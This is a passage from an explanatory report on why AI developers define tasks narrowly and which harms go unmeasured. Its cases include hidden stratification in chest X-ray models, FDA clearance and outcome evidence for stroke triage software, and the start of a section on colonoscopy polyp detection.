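# Why AI developers define tasks narrowly, and which harms that leaves unmeasured

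## What a task definition includes, and why developers narrow it

An AI system's task definition specifies what the system receives, what it should produce, whose cases it handles, who acts on the output and what counts as success. These choices determine what people test the system on. Every system needs them because the goals that lead people to build one are too loose to test. For example, a hospital wants patients with lung disease to get better care, but a team can't score a system on that goal. The team therefore chooses a narrower task that the system can attempt and a person can mark right or wrong, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Whatever the team leaves out, including harms, usually goes unmeasured until after release.

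Many of these systems are machine learning models, programs that learn a pattern from past examples. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual sequence. A team chooses a population, the inputs, and the answers to predict. It then trains the model on one part of the data and scores it on another part that was held back. The team may also compare the model with others on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule.

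### The choices, and what each one leaves out

A task definition often specifies the input and the population together. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial chest X-ray product on patients aged 16 or over with at least one frontal image, because that was the product's intended use, the maker's official statement of what a product is for, who uses it and on whom. The results therefore don't show how well the product works on children. The timing of a prediction can matter as much as the age of the population. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that wants to predict who will fail to graduate and must decide whether to make predictions for seventh, ninth or eleventh graders. If it chooses eleventh graders, the model will miss students who have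 already left.

The label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict and that testers score it against. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) set out to flag larger lung collapses, which are potential emergencies, so the label leaves finding small ones out of the task. Often nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, so the team uses an easily recorded substitute, called a proxy. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests as a proxy for crime and prescriptions of pain medication as a proxy for pain. Cost can also be a proxy for medical need.

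A task definition includes the unit of scoring, such as a single image or a whole examination, and this choice can hide an error. The product that Tang and colleagues tested gives one answer per examination, however many images the examination contains. In one case, the first image showed a feeding tube wrongly placed in the oesophagus and the second showed it in the stomach, presumably after staff had pushed it further in. The software missed the bad position. Scoring each image would have treated the two positions as separate questions.

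Then there is the measure of success. Three measures come up constantly in medical AI:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. If 100 patients have a collapsed lung and the system flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If the same system also flags 60 patients whose lungs are fine, 90 of its 150 alerts are right, and the value is 0.60.
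- AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

All three depend on which cases the test includes. Tang and colleagues note that including many images with no tube raises the score for judging a tube's position, because those images are easy to get right. They left such images out of that part of the test and got AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 for position, compared with more than 0.99 for detecting a tube.

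The comparator is whatever the system has to beat, and the choice of comparator can change the conclusion. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection* reports how well readers found lung opacities with and without software. Without it, their sensitivity was 78.4% on images that also showed a medical device and 90.2% on images that did not. The version tuned for sensitivity raised this by about nine points in the first group and about two in the second. Comparing the software only with rival software would have missed that difference. The user is the easiest part of the definition to forget, because a dataset held back for testing doesn't include one.

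### A worked example: collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of what a reasonable-looking label can hide. The study used a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The researchers tested an existing model that reproduced a published system and got an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, close to the published figure.

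A radiologist then reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. An image with a drain therefore shows a patient whose condition someone has already found. In the test set, 80% of the positive images had a drain. The radiologist sorted the images by whether they showed a drain, which gave two separate scores instead of one.

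| Test images | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Some of the gap in positive predictive value probably arises because the value falls when true cases are rarer, however good the model is. AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, so its drop from 0.94 to 0.77 is firmer evidence that the model performed worse. The model did worst on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, for whom an alert would matter most, since an untreated collapse can kill while a treated one is usually benign. The pneumothorax label was correct for both new and treated cases, but it did not distinguish between them.

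Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall score. They also tried an automatic check that grouped the positive images by how the model represented them internally. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so the check would have indicated the problem. On a second dataset, of limb X-rays, it did little to separate the hidden subgroups. Some hidden subgroups hardly matter. The limb model was weak on degenerative joint disease, for example, but the researchers thought this weakness was unlikely to have clinical consequences.

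The field has since absorbed these findings. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the drain result. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced a large part of a known performance gap between men and women to the same shortcut; with drains balanced in the data, the gap was no longer statistically significant. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses drains as a standard problem for testing corrections. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Tang and colleagues cite the drain example as a reason for checking their product by type of tube, and they found that it performed worse on one thin catheter that enters through the arm. The 0.77 describes a research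 model from 2019 and does not apply to products on sale today.

### How a goal turns into a label

The chest X-ray label came with the dataset, but in a company people more often negotiate what the label will be. Passi and Barocas (2019) could study one such negotiation closely for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* because one of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying.

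The business team defined a good lead as one that a given dealer could finance. Predicting that required records of which leads dealers had financed in the past, but few dealers shared them, so the team turned to credit scores. The company could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. The analysts then recalled a piece of market wisdom, that a score above 500 greatly improves the odds of getting a loan, and the team reduced lead quality to whether a person's score was above 500.

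The attempt still failed because too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which spans the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance. Adding free tax data did not help. The team decided against buying commercial data because it could not judge the data's value without buying it first, and two months later the company halted the project.

The two versions of the task would have treated people differently. Matching leads to dealers based on past decisions gives most applicants some chance of an offer, but it repeats whatever biases the dealers had. A cut-off at 500 removes everyone below it, but it might lead dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer. They argue that nobody on the team explicitly debated the question, and that the availability and price of data shaped the definition far more than anyone's values did.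 They also explain that a test would not have exposed a bad choice, because when training and test labels share the same flaw, the score measures how well the model predicts the flawed labels. This is one project at one company, though they report similar dynamics in other projects there.

### Three pressures towards narrow tasks

Commercial pressure is the most obvious reason developers define tasks narrowly. Buyers pay for a specific function, and developers test what helps to sell it. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people about how AI developers choose what to evaluate. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that corporate customers worry more about toxic output, which can embarrass them, than about unequal performance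 between groups.

Investors may also push developers to launch quickly, but the evidence for this is thinner. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, nearly all by the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing on people. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues think "may reflect" pressure from investors for faster launches. Listed companies could also have more units in use, which would make someone more likely to notice a fault. The link with testing is more direct, as devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

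Regulators also encourage narrow task definitions, mostly for good reasons. To keep claims honest, they require evidence for the use a developer states, so a developer that claims less has less to prove. A company that says its software moves suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's queue has to show that it picks out the right X-rays. If the company said the software saves lives, it would have to count deaths, which takes far more patients and time.

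Developers narrow benchmark tasks to make scoring practical. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) uses a language model to grade the work because human graders could not have handled nearly as many submissions. In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Bercovich argues that tasks for testing AI agents should be correct, solvable, verifiable and well specified. Scoring no longer has to mean matching one right answer. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), fixed rules score 53.6% of the tasks, an AI judge scores 31.3%, and a mixture of the two scores the rest. But AI judges can make errors, and so can fixed checks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes fixed checks that reject acceptable alternatives and others that reward a superficially correct result reached by an invalid shortcut.

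The preference for work that is easy to score also affects training. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) estimates how exposed a job is to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. It rates jobs partly on how easily someone can verify the work, from 1, where rare experts disagree, to 10, where a program can check everything. If ease of verification does affect what models can learn, work that is hard to score gets less improvement as well as less testing.

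### What narrowness buys, and what it costs

A major advantage of a narrow claim is that others can show it to be wrong. An outsider with a set of X-rays can refute "This model detects pneumothorax on frontal X-rays", whereas "This model improves chest care" is too vague to check. Outsiders did roughly this in 2019, and they could do it only because the dataset, the label and the score were all fixed and public. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) similarly argues that, in tests of AI-written research reports, fixed criteria allow comparison and show where a system failed, though a high score remains a "local pass within that task".

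Narrow claims are also easier to enforce. Black and colleagues recount how the lender Upstart agreed in 2020 with the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and a law firm to an investigation of its lending model. Because the model selected among loan applicants, the investigators could compare its selection rates for Black and white applicants. They could hardly have started with a vaguer target. They found a legally relevant difference, then searched for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy and found a candidate. Upstart had updated its own model before they finished, so a precise target does not guarantee a timely remedy.

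*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is the classic account of what a narrow task definition can miss. One of its examples is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The developers might guarantee that, at certain risk thresholds, racial disparity in treatment stays below some limit. But a judge decides whether to release or detain the defendant, and judges follow the scores inconsistently. If a judge overrides the score more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold, even if the calculations behind it were correct.

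Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, and describe four more. A tool built for one setting may mislead in another (portability). A formula for fairness may leave out parts of the idea that depend on procedure or remain in dispute (formalism). Introducing the tool may change how people behave (the ripple effect). And a team that starts from the technology never asks whether to build it (solutionism). Their argument is conceptual, and they don't count how often each trap occurs. They don't want to abolish narrow definitions, since they call abstraction essential to computer science and accept that a model of everything would be useless. They ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the technical ones. Even this modest change takes much more work, because testing a judge's decisions requires an experiment with judges, while a score can be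 tested on a file of old cases.

### Avoidance, convenience and harms nobody foresaw

An unmeasured harm, whether in stroke software or a chatbot, has three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Deliberate avoidance means that a developer knew of a possible harm, could have measured it and preferred not to. Direct proof of this is rare. The closest general evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who reviewed 186 reports that developers published with their models. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had earlier shown that they could report it. One interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". However, this evidence covers only what companies publish, and they may measure more than they disclose.

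Developers can settle for a convenient label without bad intent. They know it is wrong for the purpose, but a better one would be too expensive, so they continue with the one they have. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examines ten papers on AI tools meant to help clinicians, and in three of them the label did not match the clinical goal. One tool was meant to find the best treatment for lower back pain, but its data recorded only where patients had been referred, not whether the treatment worked. The developers of all three tools knew about the mismatch and discussed it. They continued because the data could still serve an easier goal, such as automating a step, and their summaries obscured the limitation. Ten papers are too few to estimate how common this problem is, but they show in detail how it happens.

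Some harms go unmeasured because nobody foresaw them. This is the hardest explanation to confirm afterwards, since a developer who avoided a question has every incentive to say it never came up. The chest drain problem, for example, surfaced only when a radiologist looked at the errors one by one. Harms are also harder to foresee than they seem in hindsight. When Black and colleagues asked 37 students with machine learning training to trace a known harm to its source in a system's design, many could not name a plausible cause.

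The explanations differ in what the developer knew, when they knew it, and what measuring would have required, so the explanation for the same omission can change over time. In 2018, a team that ignored chest drains could fairly say it had not thought of them. A team that ignored them now would have to explain why it skipped a published check that needs only a radiologist and a set of test images.

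## Medical device clearance in the United States: stroke triage software

In American medical device law, a product's intended use largely decides what the company must prove before selling it. For example, makers of software that looks for a blocked artery in the brain claim only that it alerts a specialist sooner, so they test whether the alerts are accurate and fast. They don't have to show that patients recover better, or that doctors read scans as carefully once they have the software.

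### How intended use sets the evidence

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which excludes some administrative, wellness and decision support software. The agency sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Intended use affects the class, because the same analysis of a scan is riskier if a doctor relies on it for a diagnosis than if it only flags the scan for someone's attention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most in class II.

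There are three main routes to market:

- 510(k) clearance is the usual route for class II. The company names a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance.
- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA's decision creates a category with its own requirements, called special controls, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.
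- Premarket approval is for class III and requires clinical evidence.

Hayes (2025) reported in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* that, of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo.

A company using the 510(k) route first states its device's intended use. It then finds an earlier device, called the predicate, with a matching intended use, compares the two and runs the tests that the category requires. This rewards companies for repeating the claims made for an earlier product. If a company claimed something new, such as fewer deaths, its device could lose its equivalence to the predicate and need a slower route.

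The categories for software that analyzes medical images depend on the information it gives the doctor. Triage software flags scans that may need urgent review, without marking a place on the image or removing any scan from the radiologist's queue. Detection software marks suspicious areas. Diagnosis software assesses a finding, for example by scoring a spot the radiologist has selected. Some products both detect and diagnose.

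The required tests also differ. A company seeking clearance for triage software tests the software alone and shows that it could get urgent scans reviewed sooner. For detection and diagnosis software, the special controls include evidence that readers perform better with it, a requirement that the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) discusses. A company that claims only triage can therefore avoid a study with radiologists.

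### The first stroke alert

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries, and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner they do it. They find the blockage with a CT angiogram, a scan taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. Usually a radiologist reads the scan and then phones a stroke specialist. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, software made by Viz.ai, to alert the specialist while the radiologist reads the scan as usual.

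Innolitics' *ContaCT* (2018) reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The software is intended as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". It receives a copy of the scan, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the distance is below a fixed threshold, it sends the specialist a phone alert with a compressed preview. The specialist must view the full images on a diagnostic screen before making any decision about care.

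Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two American sites. Neuroradiologists determined which scans showed a blockage, and about half did. The software's sensitivity was 87.8%, so it missed about one blockage in eight. Its specificity, the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly left unflagged, was 89.6%.

A smaller share of alerts would be correct in ordinary use, where blockages are rarer than in this test. If 10% of scans showed a blockage, the software would send about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 scans, a positive predictive value of 48%. The value would be 89% if half of the scans showed a blockage.

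The company also compared how long it took to notify the specialist. The radiologists' reports recorded the notification time for only 85 of the 300 scans, and Viz.ai used the 44 of these that showed a blockage and that the software had flagged. The average time from scan to notification was 58.7 minutes in ordinary care and 7.3 minutes with the software. The FDA acknowledged that using this subset might bias the result, but judged the difference too large for bias to explain. That judgement is fair for the blockages the software finds, but the comparison left out the ones it misses, for which it saves no time.

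No radiologist or specialist used the software in this test. Viz.ai did not run a study with readers because the software gave no diagnostic output apart from the alert. The FDA also reasoned that mistakes would do little harm. A specialist would need only a little time to check the scan and dismiss a false alert. If the software missed a blockage, the radiologist would still find it in the usual way, so the patient would be no worse off than without the software.

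This reasoning is sound as long as clinicians use the software as intended. But the FDA's list of risks included clinicians using the alerts to help make a diagnosis, and alerts about one patient delaying the review of another patient's images. The agency relied on design checks and labelling to control both. The harm it foresaw went unmeasured, because a test on stored scans can't show what doctors do when no alert arrives.

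The test also did not measure patients' recovery. For evidence on recovery, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. The agency noted that after the alert, getting the patient into the operating room was up to the regional health system.

### The FDA's 2022 warning

Four years later, on 11 April 2022, the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The FDA said that information from real-world use suggested that providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices", and warned that using the software in other ways could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

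In the letter, the FDA told providers not to rely on the software for diagnosis. It can't rule out a blockage, since a scan with no alert may still show one, and the FDA said it should never replace interpretation by an imaging physician. The FDA also told providers not to assume that the software checks every artery in the brain. Products cover different arteries, so the FDA advised providers to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer.

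The FDA considered the danger real, but its letter gave no number of misread scans or injured patients, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem was. Even so, the warning weakens the 2018 argument about missed blockages. If a tired doctor at night takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, a miss by the software can delay the diagnosis.

Vague product descriptions may contribute to the problem. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in 2026 that some intended use statements for radiology AI fail to distinguish the physicians who should interpret the output from other staff who may see it. The College linked some of this vagueness to products that companies install across a whole hospital organisation, and said the vagueness can lead to uses that change the risk.

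### Later products with broader claims

When the FDA authorised ContaCT, it explained that later triage software with the same imaging use could go through 510(k). In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iSchemaView's Rapid Vessel Occlusion this way, with the company's own Rapid CTA 360 as the predicate. According to the comparison table in the company's submission, both products analyse CT angiograms with machine learning and send an alert with compressed images, and neither is for diagnosis.

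The new product covers fewer arteries than its predicate, Rapid CTA 360. It checks for blockages in the internal carotid artery, the first two segments of the middle cerebral artery, and the basilar artery. Rapid CTA 360 also covers the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries, the vertebral arteries, and a further segment of the middle cerebral artery. A hospital that replaced Rapid CTA 360 with the new product would lose alerts for those additional vessels. In its 2022 letter, the FDA asked hospitals to check for this kind of difference.

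iSchemaView reported a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 90.5% on 282 scans. This main result left out 32 scans in which an artery was severely narrowed. When the company included them, sensitivity fell to 86.9%, which implies that the software flagged about 18 of the 32. Whether the other 14 count as misses depends on whether finding a severely narrowed artery is part of the task. The result for the basilar artery is also uncertain. It rests on 19 blockages, and the sensitivity of 84.2% has a 95% confidence interval from 62.4% to 94.5%.

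Stroke triage software with broader claims has still been tested mainly on whether it agrees with experts about stored scans. Innolitics' *Rapid CTA 360* reports a sensitivity of 92.1% on 403 scans for software that covers medium-sized arteries as well as large ones. For another product, Innolitics' *Methinks CTA Stroke* reports a sensitivity of 98.2% on 336 scans. Some test sets have become more varied. For example, the scans for Rapid Vessel Occlusion came from 33 sites, compared with two for ContaCT.

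### Treatment times and recovery

The strongest study of how these alerts work in hospitals is a randomised trial in the Houston area, reported by Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. Four stroke centres switched on Viz.ai's alerts one at a time, in random order, except that the academic hospital went last. The researchers chose this design because hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so other improvements could look like effects of the software in a simple before-and-after comparison.

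The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. With the alerts, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival at the hospital. This gain is much smaller than the 51 minutes saved on notification in Viz.ai's own study, but the two studies measured different intervals at different hospitals, and notification is only one step on the way to treatment. The alerts also came with a secure messaging app, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the image analysis.

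The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care*, a 2026 review, reports an odds ratio of 1.3 for functional independence at 90 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a serious harm. If each minute saved adds 4.2 days of healthy life, saving 11 minutes would give the average patient about 47 days. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but a trial of 243 people would be very unlikely to detect it.

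Deaths fell from 31% of patients before the alerts to 13% after, but it would be risky to credit the software with this. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues recorded deaths as a safety outcome and compared the groups without adjusting for other differences, and patients in the later group had slightly less brain damage visible on their first scans. Eleven minutes also seems too short to explain such a large drop.

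The trial also used a narrow task definition. It counted only patients who received a thrombectomy, which left out anyone whose blockage went unnoticed and untreated. It therefore couldn't detect the main harm described in the FDA's letter.

The Spanish study *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) examined two hospitals that can't perform thrombectomies and have to send patients elsewhere. It compared 129 patients transferred before the hospitals began using Methinks software with 136 transferred afterwards. The researchers expected doctors to request transfers sooner with the software, but the adjusted difference was only 2.4 minutes, and its confidence interval included zero.

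Treatment nevertheless began about 31 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival at the first hospital, probably because more of the scanning was done there. The share of patients who had a CT angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, and repeat imaging at the second fell from 79% to 42%. Disability at 90 days was the same in both groups. The study was not randomised, and more patients in the later group had a large blockage, so other changes may have contributed. A test of the software's accuracy could not have predicted this result, because most of the time saved seems to have come from skipping a second scan.

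Other before-and-after studies are more favourable. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster treatment with Viz.ai's product among 222 patients at one centre. One of the researchers worked for Viz.ai. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* reports faster treatment and better clinical outcomes with a product called Heuron ELVO. Both studies have the weakness that the Houston researchers tried to avoid. There is good evidence that the alerts can save time, but it remains uncertain whether they reduce disability.

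### How many AI devices have outcome trials

Stroke software has more evidence of this kind than most medical AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered trial. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

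The researchers then sorted the trials by primary endpoint, the main result each set out to measure. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, a stand-in for benefit to the patient. Three measured a process, such as how efficiently staff worked, and only three measured a patient-centred outcome, such as death, stroke or disability.

The count is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's published summaries, some of which they couldn't open, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A summary written at clearance will usually omit a trial that starts later, as the Houston trial did. Companies may also hold unpublished results. The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested" on patient outcomes is stronger than the method supports. The census also has no comparison group of devices without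 AI, so it can't show whether AI devices are tested on patient outcomes less often than other devices.

Even so, the undercount would have to be enormous to change the general picture, which also fits what companies tell the FDA. Of the 903 devices on the list Hayes describes, 505 had a clinical performance study of some kind when the FDA authorised them. Fewer than a third of those studies reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

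### What recalls reveal

Recalls are another way to assess whether testing before sale matters. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
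| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. This doesn't prove that studies prevent recalls, because a company that runs one may be more careful in other ways. Product type also matters, since companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices such as stroke alerts. After Ren and colleagues accounted for such differences, missing study information was associated with a 39% higher hazard, or rate, of recall. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value under their model, ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high.

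The researchers also looked at the problems reported with each device. Problems of use, including use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, had the clearest link to recall. They were associated with 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which narrowly includes 1, or no effect. Most of the other intervals also include no effect. The result fits the FDA's concern about stroke software but is weak evidence on its own.

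Recalls often follow soon after clearance. In the study described earlier, Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, 43.4% of them within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Companies attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors. A longer test before sale might have revealed some of these errors.

But recalls can't settle the question, because they depend on someone recognising a fault. If doctors gradually pay less attention to scans that produce no alert, there may be nothing to recall, because the software still works as its maker described.

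### Why companies can stop at clearance

Companies have financial reasons not to run trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value young medical AI companies more for milestones such as clearance than for proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. Trials are slow and expensive, and a company may replace the version being tested before the trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues offer this to explain the shortage of trials, but they didn't test the explanation in their census.

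Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, granted an additional payment for automated detection of these stroke-causing blockages in 2021, before the Houston trial had reported. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the payment as recognition of better patient outcomes, so it was not simply a reward for clearance, but the earlier studies they describe were mostly before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals. Clearance and payment then made stronger evidence harder to collect, because the Houston team was reluctant to withhold the software from patients for long.

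Clearance also affects billing. According to the American College of Radiology, a procedure can get a permanent billing code only if any device it needs has FDA clearance, where the law requires it. The procedure must also be widely used and supported by published clinical evidence. Radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for checking that AI works on their own patients. Large hospitals may be able to cover the cost, but small practices mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

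There is still a good case for the current system. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and requiring a trial that measures death or disability for each one would delay useful products. A stroke alert adds to the care a patient already gets, and the benefit of faster thrombectomy is well established, so it's reasonable to ask for less evidence than for a new drug. The FDA also monitors devices after sale by requiring companies to report adverse events and maintain quality systems, and by collecting reports from hospitals and clinicians. The 2022 letter is an example of that oversight working, since the FDA noticed a problem in real use and warned people about it.

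This defence is strongest for harms that someone can see and report, such as a program that crashes. A late diagnosis is harder to trace to software that sent no alert, because many stroke patients do badly anyway. The FDA accepted in the letter that a device's performance in practice may not match the data collected before it was sold, and in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure performance in practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use.

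### The request to skip 510(k) review

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to rely much more on checks after sale. Its petition, which Carey describes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, covered triage, detection and diagnosis software. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance for a related product could sell new ones without another 510(k) review, but it would have to monitor their performance and train users. A clearance for triage would count only towards other triage products.

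Harrison.ai argued in its petition that the American review process is so burdensome that manufacturers often offer much less in the United States than in Europe, and seek clearance only for particular types of scan and "narrowly defined diagnostic tasks". The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but the petition is useful testimony from inside the industry that the review process affects how companies define tasks.

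The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026, for reasons Carey sets out in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next product competently. It had looked at every submission over several years in one category of this software, and had put all of them on hold at some point. Each hold was partly due to problems with test methods or results, and many of the companies already had an authorisation. The agency also said that detection software and diagnosis software need different methods of evaluation, so experience with one may not carry over to the other.

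Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software went wrong. The FDA disagreed, because the true answer is often unknown when the doctor has to act. With a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. This is a strong objection to relying on monitoring after sale, since users can't report errors they can't recognise. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency also concluded it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

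The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes future changes to a product and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the product. The plan for Rapid Vessel Occlusion lets iSchemaView retrain the software on more data or adapt it to new scanners without another submission, provided that each new version performs no worse than the one cleared in July 2026. The baseline is the software's sensitivity and specificity on the original 282 scans.

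## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: more growths found, uncertain effect on cancer

Researchers have tested software that finds growths in the bowel far more thoroughly than stroke alerts, with more than 40 randomised trials. Doctors found more growths when they used the software, but none of the trials measured whether fewer patients later got cancer. Some evidence also suggests that doctors who get used to the software find fewer growths when it is off.

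### Why detection became the measure

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon, then looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, while drawing the tube back out. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, typically over 5 to 10 years (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, 2026). Endoscopists remove them during the examination, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. However, endoscopists could miss 20–30% of adenomas during screening, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* (2019).

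Detection software reads the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides what it is and whether to remove it.

Patients hope the software will lower their chance of getting bowel cancer or dying of it, but a trial that measured this would have to be very large. The central estimate of a model described below is that the software would cut the number of cancers over ten years from 82 to 71 per 10,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need roughly 100,000 people in each group, followed for a decade.

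Researchers therefore use the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals already judged endoscopists by this rate before the software existed. It varies from 7% to 53% between endoscopists, and Zhang and colleagues report that each one-point rise is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after colonoscopy, which is strong support for using the rate as a proxy.

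The adenoma detection rate counts patients with at least one adenoma, so an endoscopist who finds one and stops looking scores as well as one who finds five. A tiny adenoma also counts as much as a large one, although large ones are more likely to become cancer. The link between higher rates and fewer cancers comes from comparing endoscopists. Those with high rates probably inspect the whole colon more carefully, and so find more of the dangerous growths too. If software raises the rate mainly by finding more tiny adenomas, it may prevent fewer cancers than the link suggests.

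### The evidence for GI Genius

On 9 April 2021 the FDA authorised the first product of this kind, Cosmo Artificial Intelligence's GI Genius, through the De Novo route. Innolitics' *GI Genius* reproduces the decision summary. The device's stated use is to help endoscopists detect growths such as polyps and adenomas in real time during screening and surveillance (repeat examinations of people who have already had polyps). The FDA said in its announcement that the device does not classify a growth or suggest what to do about it.

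Cosmo first ran the software alone on 150 stored videos, which contained 338 polyps that doctors had removed. The software marked 82% of them before the average endoscopist noticed them. It also marked about 156 false targets per examination, though only about four stayed marked for more than a second.

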